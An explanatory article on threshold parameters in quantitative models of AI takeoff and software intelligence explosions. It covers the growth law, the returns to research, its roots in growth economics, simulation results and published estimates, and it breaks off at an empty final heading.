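# Knife-edge parameters in models of AI takeoff, timelines and risk

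## What is a knife-edge parameter?

Researchers use mathematical models to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, when it will reach a given level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Several of the best-known models have a threshold parameter, a number with a critical value below which progress gradually slows and above which it keeps accelerating. In epidemiology, the average number of people each carrier infects is a threshold parameter, because an infection dies out if that number is below one and spreads if it is above one.

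People who argue about AI often call these parameters "knife-edge". The term comes from economic growth theory, where it refers more narrowly to a result that holds only if a parameter equals one exact value.

### The growth law

The threshold that comes up most often in the AI debate belongs to a law for the growth of software. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing achieves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give one way to measure it: the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The law is

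dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent takes more explaining. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the discovery of new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) measures how productive each one is. λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make discoveries only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a fixed team can produce. If β is 0, past discoveries do not change that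 percentage.

Now suppose that the software does the research itself, on a fixed stock of computers (whether it could is a separate question). The effective number of researchers then rises in proportion to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis on the website of the research group Forethought, therefore replaces L with computing power times A. The two powers of A combine into A^(1 + λ − β), and everything else is absorbed into the constant c.

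Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ − β), so whether growth accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If research input keeps doubling, each doubling produces r doublings of A.

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, but A keeps growing. With β at 1 and r at 0.9, for example, A eventually rises as the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but has no upper limit.

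When r is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential.

When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. With β at 1 and r at 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Nothing real reaches infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the date as a warning that something the equation leaves out must take over before then.

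(Anyone who goes back to that analysis should know that its "r" is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions cross the threshold at 1, and they coincide when β is 1, but elsewhere they differ.)

### One year and five years

If β = 1 and A initially doubles every 4.5 months, solving the equation for three values of r gives the following multiples of the starting level.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
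|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 6.35 | 7.72 |
| 2 | 23 | 40 | 101 |
| 3 | 82 | 256 | 3,250 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,600 | 690,000 |
| 5 | 700 | 10,300 | 160 billion |

After a year the three cases are hard to tell apart. Measurements of software efficiency are so rough that 5.45 and 7.72 might well look like the same result. After five years the cases are very different, and with r at 1.1 the singularity is only five months away, at 5.4 years.

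Near the threshold of r = 1, a small change in r shifts the natural logarithm of A by about (g × t)²/2 times that change, where g is the initial growth rate. The effect is therefore twenty-five times as large over a horizon five times as long. On any given date, A changes smoothly as r crosses 1. Raising r from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the five-year multiple from about 6,900 to about 16,300, which is a big difference but an unremarkable one for technology forecasting. The singularity is 54 years away at r = 1.01 and 541 years away at r = 1.001.

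A threshold can therefore matter enormously in the long run and hardly at all over the period someone is planning for. The value of r determines which side of the threshold a model is on, but the pace also depends on β. The singularity arrives after 1/(g × β × (r − 1)) years, so with r still at 1.1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 puts it nearly eleven years away. How soon the effect becomes noticeable depends on the gap between λ and β.

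### Steep slopes and exact values

A forecast can be very sensitive to a parameter that has no threshold, such as the initial doubling time. If r stays at 1, shortening the doubling time from 4.5 months to 3 raises the five-year multiple from about 10,000 to about a million, but growth is exponential at any doubling time. Such steep but smooth sensitivity is a reason to measure the parameter better and use wide error bars, but not to divide the future into two scenarios.

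The growth law changes regime at r = 1. Long-run behaviour above 1 differs in kind from behaviour below 1, and each regime covers a wide range of values. An argument that software progress will accelerate requires r to be above 1, but it holds whether r is 1.05 or 3.

A result that needs one exact value is more fragile. Exponential growth in this law requires r to be exactly 1, so even 1.0001 rules it out. Growth economists worried about this kind of fragility, and their dispute over it helps show what the "knife-edge" objection can establish.

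The metaphor dates from 1956, when the economist Robert Solow used it in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* to criticise a line of thought that he attributed to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. If people save 12 per cent of what they produce, and each pound of yearly output takes four pounds of capital, then capital can grow by 3 per cent a year. If the workforce also grows by 3 per cent, the two stay in balance. If it grows by 4 per cent, there are too few machines and unemployment rises every year. If it grows by only 2 per cent, unused capital piles up. In his Nobel lecture decades later, Solow recalled that this story had "felt wrong", and said that a visitor from Mars who had read it would have expected to find capitalism in ruins.

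Solow traced the knife-edge to one assumption in the equations, that capital and labour combine in fixed proportions. If firms can instead use more workers per machine when workers are plentiful, the ratio of capital to labour adjusts until both grow at the same rate. The knife-edge disappears under the most common formula for production, the Cobb–Douglas function, though Solow noted that other formulas could still produce instability.

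The textbook version of this episode is unfair to Harrod. In *Solow's Harrod*, Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) reread the original papers and found that the word "knife-edge" was Solow's, that Harrod was writing about medium-run instability rather than long-run growth, and that his argument did not use a fixed-proportions formula.

The first models in which research drives growth, from around 1990, in effect set β to zero. In these models, a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth. Jones (1995) pointed out that the numbers of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially while growth rates had shown no such trend. In a later survey of growth and ideas, Jones reported that the research workforce of five large economies rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while income per person in the United States kept growing at about 1.8 per cent a year, its average since 1870.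 The natural fix is to set β above zero. In the long run A then grows at r times the growth rate of the research workforce, and a research subsidy raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

In these models the critical value is β = 0, whereas in the software law it is λ = β. The equation for discovery is the same, but the threshold depends on who does the research. In these models the researchers are people, whose numbers grow for reasons outside the model, while in the software law they are software, whose effective numbers grow with A.

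After arguing against β = 0, Jones conceded in the survey that the evidence did not rule out a β of 0.05, and that the economics at 0.05 could not be very different from the economics at zero. A rough calculation supports this. When β is positive, the extra growth from a small one-off research subsidy decays at a rate of β times the growth rate of A. With β at 0.05 and A growing by 2 per cent a year, half of the boost would remain after nearly 700 years, so although it is temporary in theory, policymakers could treat it as effectively permanent.

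Other economists tried to remove the link between population and growth rates while still letting policy speed up growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that their models needed the number of product lines to rise exactly in proportion to population, in addition to the original exact condition on ideas. If either condition failed, growth exploded or fell back into one of the older patterns.

By then the complaint had been extended to every model that produces steady exponential growth forever, because any such model must contain an equation in which some quantity's growth is exactly proportional to its size. Jones accepted this and set the task of finding where proportionality is most believable. Jones's own candidate was population, since twice as many people tend to have twice as many children.

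*Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) formally defines a condition on parameters as a knife-edge if the set of values that satisfy it has an empty interior, which means that any permitted value can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that it no longer satisfies the condition. By this definition "r equals 1" is a knife-edge condition and "r is greater than 1" is not, because 1.1 can change to 1.09 or 1.11 and still satisfy it. Much of the discussion of knife-edges in AI forecasting therefore misuses the term, because the concern there is that an estimate lies near a threshold.

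Growiec then proved that economists could not avoid knife-edge conditions by giving up on exponential growth. Any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that a modeller fixes in advance, including a logistic curve, requires at least one such condition. And any model with unlimited growth can be extended by a term, however small, that makes it explode in finite time or keeps it within bounds. Because this is true of every such model, finding such a term proves little about any one of them. It matters more whether the term is realistic and how long its effects take to show. Growiec noted that over a limited period the divergence may stay within reasonable bounds, and that nobody knows whether it would appear "in 5 or in 555 years". In the software example, the step from r = 1.1 to r = 1.001 covers almost exactly that range.

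Data cannot establish that proportionality is exact either. Growiec observed that, whatever the data, no statistical test can rule out a small enough departure from it. Data can, however, show that r is well above or below a threshold of 1, and are inconclusive only when the estimate's uncertainty range includes 1.

### The audit questions

Out of this history come five questions to put to any model whose conclusion seems to turn on one parameter.

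1. Where is the threshold?
2. Where does the evidence place the parameter, and with how much uncertainty?
3. Does the threshold depend on the form of the equations?
4. Does crossing it change the answer within the period and the range that matter?
5. Does crossing it change a decision?

A forecast often gives only a parameter's threshold or only its estimated value, but readers need both to see which side of the threshold the estimate is on and how far it would have to move to cross it. Cunningham and colleagues give both. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. They also report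 signs that this figure has been rising, so it may not stay below the threshold next year.

The third question, which Solow raised about the Harrod-Domar model, is whether the knife edge results from the model's assumed functional form. The software law assumes that growth depends on a fixed power of A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that exponential growth looks vanishingly unlikely only if one accepts that form and imagines drawing the exponent at random. Equations that are not power laws can behave differently. Even within the usual form, the elasticities may drift. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, so they do not treat acceleration at one moment as proof that growth will accelerate forever.

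For the fourth question, the range matters as much as the period. Suppose that software efficiency can improve a thousandfold before it meets some physical limit. In the worked example, A reaches that limit in 5.4 years with r at 0.9, in 3.7 years with r at 1, and in 2.7 years with r at 1.1, before the singularity would occur. The difference between fading and explosive growth is then a factor of two in the waiting time. That is still important, but forecasters routinely handle differences of that size.

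The answer to the last question depends on who is asking. A regulator who needs rules in place before A has grown tenfold has about 17 months if r is 0.9 and about 13 if r is 1.1, and would probably start drafting now in either case. For someone deciding whether to build an institution that takes four years to set up, A would improve 250-fold before it opens if r is 0.9 and 690,000-fold if r is 1.1, so the value of r could determine whether they build it.

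## Would automating AI research make progress accelerate by itself?

The idea that AI could drive its own progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

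Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. If each machine designs a better successor but the improvements keep shrinking, progress fizzles out. Yudkowsky therefore asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself.

Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether its reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had reached the same k on their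 own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depended on the generation time, which is how long one pass around the loop takes, and the late neutrons lengthened it enough to make growth 1,200 times slower.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI: a fizzle if k is below 1, a steady "combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and an explosion if it is far above 1. The fizzle would occur if each further step in performance took exponentially more computing. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate k precisely, and left the shape of the returns as an open problem.

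In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether automating AI research would lead to self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers. Their answer depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort, which researchers can try to estimate from the history of AI. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r. Forethought put the chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

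### The step that creates the threshold

The threshold at r = 1 depends on the AI workforce growing in proportion to software efficiency, A. With a fixed team of human researchers, the exponent on A in the growth rate would be −β. The growing AI workforce adds λ to that exponent.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, consider two cases. If A measures how efficiently a given system runs, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many copies, so proportionality is automatic. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a system of a given ability, doubling it yields a more capable system instead of more copies. Proportionality then requires the extra capability to be worth as much to research as twice the staff, which they call a potentially questionable assumption. Existing estimates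 of r use training efficiency, so they depend on this assumption.

If the workforce instead grows as A^c, the exponent becomes cλ − β, and the threshold moves from r = 1 to r = 1/c. When c is 2, software progress accelerates at any r above 0.5.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden choose units that keep c at 1. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. The threshold therefore stays at 1, but the uncertainty moves into the estimate of r. Their guess that one doubling of training efficiency helps research as much as two doublings of copies doubles that estimate.

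### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the central estimates for three fields of AI from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and so takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent figure for training efficiency. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

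4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, developers would need only five weeks to make the progress that takes a year at today's pace. The equation is close to breaking down by then, because even infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months in total.

Keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, but lowering λ, gives the other regime.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Pace after 17 months | Later pace |
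|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 10 times the start | infinite at 19 months |
| 1.06 | 1.05 | 97% | 1.15 times | tenfold after 10 years |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 104% | 0.88 times | halved after 11 years |

After 17 months, the two cases on either side of the threshold differ by less than a third, while the case at r = 1.39 is far ahead of both. The dramatic result needs r to be well above 1, so showing only that r exceeds 1 is not enough.

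The date also depends on λ, not just r. Davidson and Houlden use a median λ of 0.3. (Their own λ is 0.6, which they halve because computing power for experiments stays fixed; λ here means the halved value.) With λ at 0.3 instead of the calculation's 1.40, and r still at 1.39, the pace takes six years to rise tenfold instead of 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, whereas one would expect duplicated work to keep that figure below two.

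Chan and colleagues leave out shortages of computing power and data. Two of the three uncertainty ranges behind their averages also extend below r = 1. When Ho and Whitfill adjusted their own estimates for scarce computing power, all of them fell below 1. The calculation is cautious in one respect, though, because it starts from today's pace, as if replacing human researchers with AI brought no immediate gain.

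### Room for improvement

A model in which A goes to infinity must break down at some point, because no software will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Forethought compares the process to the growth of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years, then 140, 60 and 40. The next doubling, from 6.4 billion in 2000, is already behind that trend. Forethought concludes that accelerating growth is only ever one part of an S-curve.

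Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement in two steps. A human brain performs something like 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train, so matching human learning would reduce the computation needed by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or between two and six given the uncertainty. They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People take in very little data for the size of their brains and spend only a fraction of their lives studying their own field. Evolution was also constrained by the brain's slow signals and the size of the skull. The factors they list add up to between four and fourteen orders of magnitude, but they cut the top figure to ten in case some gains were counted twice.

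Together the two steps give 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 for a system that takes ten times as much computing to train. These figures far exceed the gains seen so far, such as the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 since 2019, which is a little under three orders of magnitude.

The ceiling matters because the pace of progress rises only as A grows. The pace is proportional to A^(λ − β), so a tenfold rise requires A to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(λ − β)). That factor is about 370 with the values that Chan and colleagues use, well below any of these ceilings, but about 10^20 with λ at 1.06 and r at 1.05, which is above all of them.

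The nearer the ceiling, therefore, the further above 1 r must be for a tenfold pace. If β stays at 1.01, the r needed rises from 1 to 1.08 with a ceiling twelve orders of magnitude away, to 1.17 with one six orders away, and to 1.33 with one three orders away. These figures assume that returns stay constant until software hits the ceiling. If returns worsen on the way up, r must be higher still.

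### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden combine the returns, the ceiling and the immediate gain from automation in one model. They run it many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they consider plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation).

The first input is the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress outpaces its 2020–2024 rate once AI has taken over the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model gave estimates of the resulting speed-up between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 and put the median lower, at 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

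Even a 900-fold increase may be modest. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

The second input is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the ceiling, which ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. AI developers have recently gained about one order of magnitude a year from hardware and software combined, so the distance equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. A fourth input, λ, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 and affects how sharply the pace changes.

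Each run then proceeds one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, so doublings get shorter while r is above 1 and longer once it is below. After every doubling, r drops by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and if it starts at 2, it does so halfway. Because r always falls to zero by the ceiling, every run ends in the fading regime. Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong, because returns might collapse early or hold up until software is close to the limit.

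They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at recent rates, with software and hardware each contributing half, but the simulated progress comes from software alone.

With software doubling every three months before automation, a year of overall AI progress corresponds to eight doublings. A speed-up of 8 therefore yields four years of progress per year from the first day, whatever r is. To show how much of the result comes from r being above 1, the right-hand column below gives the probabilities if every run kept its initial pace until it hit the ceiling.

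| Outcome | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

On balance, the feedback loop adds nothing to the best-known result, three years of progress in one, because some runs accelerate, others fade, and the two effects roughly cancel. It is a coincidence that the 57 per cent is so close to the share of runs in which r starts above 1, which is 58 per cent, so the figure should not be read as the probability that r is above 1. The first year still brings 3.1 years of progress when r is exactly 1 and the other inputs are at their medians, while no year brings three when r is 1.2 and the speed-up is only 4.

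Progress doesn't jump when r crosses the threshold either. At the same median inputs, the first year brings 2.6 years of progress if r starts at 0.9, 3.7 if it starts at 1.1, and 4.4 if it starts at 1.2. In the last case, Davidson and Houlden's central one, the pace peaks only about a third above its initial level. Ten years of progress in the first year would require an r of about 2.4.

The more extreme outcomes do depend on acceleration, and the outcome in the last row of the table depends on it completely. The same pattern appears in a variant of the simulation in which Davidson and Houlden let the speed-up build over five years. This variant starts from today's AI, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in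 one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent.

The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, so evidence about that speed-up is especially valuable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gathered some during an eleven-week study of Anthropic, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

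Humans still do much of the research there, so if the central estimate is right, a twofold speed-up at full automation looks low. Part of the speed-up would also already be happening, spread over years. The simulation's main version, in which the whole speed-up arrives at once, would then exaggerate how abrupt the change is.

### Time for retraining

An AI system that has already finished training can't fully benefit from better algorithms. To get the full benefit, developers have to train a new system, which takes about three months for a leading model. If every generation needs its own three-month training run, each cycle of AI improving AI might never take less than three months.

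Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally capable system in half the time. Davidson roughly estimates that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. A sixth doubling would then let developers halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. This delay cannot turn acceleration into a slowdown, so the threshold stays at r = 1.

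The reply assumes that developers can spread a training run across enough chips to finish it faster, and that they have been shortening their runs all along. Davidson also tried a case in which full automation arrives suddenly while training still takes 100 days. In one comparison, software took 16 months to go to infinity, instead of 5 months without retraining. Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely under these conditions, unless developers could make large gains without retraining, for example through better prompting and tools. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such workarounds can help.

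Davidson and Houlden added the extra doubling to their simulation and got almost the same probabilities as before. But that version assumes that training runs gradually get shorter. If 100-day runs are still normal when full automation arrives, the burst of progress could come many months later than in the simulation, even with r well above 1.

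## How well can the returns to AI research be measured?

Researchers estimate r from the past, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In the discovery equation, the growth rate of software efficiency is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If that rate holds steady, the push from growing research input, L, must cancel the drag from a rising A:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

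Rearranging gives r, which is λ/β:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10.

Cunningham and colleagues' central figure for both rates is a tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1. They also list several alternative figures, and r depends heavily on which ones are used.

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | r if research input doubles every year | r if it grows 2.5-fold | r if it triples |
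|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.51 | 2.10 |

The first three rows give estimates for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and the last two give estimates for the whole process of building a model. The columns span the published figures for staff growth at leading AI companies. If research input had really grown 2.5-fold every year, someone who believed it had tripled would report an r of 1.0 instead of 1.2.

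The two rates often come from different periods as well. The tripling of efficiency comes from language models published between 2012 and 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022. If research input grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate understates r.

### Chess, where the records are best

Dividing the growth rates also assumes steady progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests how much this matters using Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish detailed records. The paper measures output by the program's playing strength, counting about 99 extra rating points as a doubling of efficiency because doubling the computing time adds roughly that many. It measures input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. The data include 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013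 and 2024.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full equation to the whole series, allowing for random jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

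The two answers differ so much because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at its long-run rate. With r at 0.83 and input growing by 23 per cent a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19 per cent a year. It was actually growing by 55 per cent a year, and the fitted equation implies that this rate was falling by about a sixth each year. Simple division overstates r when growth is slowing and understates it when growth is speeding up.

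The threshold of 1 lies only 1.2 standard errors above the chess estimate, so the data do not rule out an r above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives chess more weight than any other field because the chess data are the best. It calls the result weak evidence against a runaway acceleration, provided that AI research resembles improving a chess engine.

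When software and research input both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β, r, but not either value separately. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with US productivity, which was so closely correlated with the number of researchers that 67 years of data were equivalent to about three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β. The pace of any acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β, so even a perfect estimate of r would not be enough to predict its timing.

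### Estimates from a single growth rate

No field of AI has a record as detailed as Stockfish's. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for output, a halving every nine months in the computing needed to reach a given accuracy. They also had one such figure each for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a method of optimisation) and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true). They measured input by counting the authors who published in each field.

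One growth rate cannot pin down an equation with four unknowns. They therefore began with a deliberately vague prior, in which r had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the single observation. Ho and Whitfill used the same method in 2025 and added language models. (They describe their input as the number of papers, Chan and colleagues as the number of authors.)

The table also includes Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists among the published estimates. The chess interval is calculated from the standard error, and the other intervals are the researchers' own.

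| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | No |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Yes |
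| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | No |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 (a range, not a 90% interval) | At its lower end |

Two intervals lie entirely above 1, but neither is strong evidence that the true value is above 1. Erdil and colleagues inferred the growth rate for SAT solvers from a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, which they combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The interval for language models is more relevant, but if it is biased upward by 7 per cent, the corrected interval would include 1.

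The estimates in the table are not independent either. Both estimates for computer vision use the same method and the same database of publications, and they still differ by 0.18. Forethought gives Eth and Davidson's reasonable range as 0.5 to 2 rather than 1 to 4.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some reason to think r is too. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty within the model. Erdil and colleagues warn that with so little data they could not test whether the model fits, and that the results depend on the exact choice of prior.

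### Which way the errors point

Counting the authors or papers in one field leaves out the research it draws on from neighbouring fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. The omission matters only if the neighbouring fields grow at a different rate, but they often do. A young, narrow field starts from almost nothing and tends to grow faster than the wider discipline, so a narrow count overstates the growth of research input and makes the estimate of r too low.

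The estimate of r can depend heavily on which researchers are counted. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew by 90 per cent a year, which gives an r of 1.45 by simple division. If the community that drove progress grew by only 50 per cent a year, r would be 2.3.

Growth in computing power probably biases r the other way. Researchers had more computers to experiment with every year, and in an estimate based on the number of authors, progress that the extra hardware made possible is attributed to the researchers. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

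A second calculation by Ho and Whitfill gives a sense of the size of this bias. It covers OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when staff grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.85 a year and spending on computing at about 1.3, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29. Ho and Whitfill instead weighted the two inputs by their shares of research spending, with computing at about two-thirds, and on that basis r is 0.96. Whether computing counts as a research input therefore decides the side of the threshold. (This calculation has a bias of its own, because OpenAI also benefits from outside research, which has probably grown more slowly.)

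A related problem is that many improvements help only large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that the study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year.

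If the stock of computers were fixed, developers could not keep unlocking gains by training ever larger models, so r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute stays at 100 units, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvements add nothing.

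They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build such models and had no reason to look for other kinds of algorithm. If computing stopped growing, developers could redirect the search. The scale-independent rate of 9 per cent a year would then be a poor guide to what research could achieve on fixed hardware.

The estimates for AI also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Those for computer vision and language models measure training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much practice a system needs. But the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run depends on inference efficiency, the work a trained model does per unit of computing. Nobody knows how closely the returns for these measures match, so the direction of the error is unknown. Tadepalli relied mainly on inference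 efficiency and estimated 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Finally, most estimates leave out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. This makes r too low if the people who do that work count as input but their results don't count as output. In the first table, including post-training raises r from 1.0 to between 1.1 and 2.1, with research input tripling every year.

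The biases do not simply cancel, and correcting for them takes a good deal of judgement. Davidson has explained how the median of 1.2 in the simulation with Houlden came about:

1. The starting point was 1.4, from computer vision.
2. Davidson doubled it to 2.8 to allow for gains in capability.
3. Post-training raised it to about 4.
4. The lack of growth in computing for experiments lowered it to 3.
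5. The fixed scale of hardware lowered it to 1.7. Here Davidson used an estimate by OpenAI that image recognition had become twice as efficient every 16 months, instead of every nine.
6. Returns that worsen by 2030 brought it to 1.2.

The doubling in the second step is a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would give a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5. Uncertainty in this one factor, out of five, can therefore move the estimate from the threshold to well above it.

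### Experiments and company records

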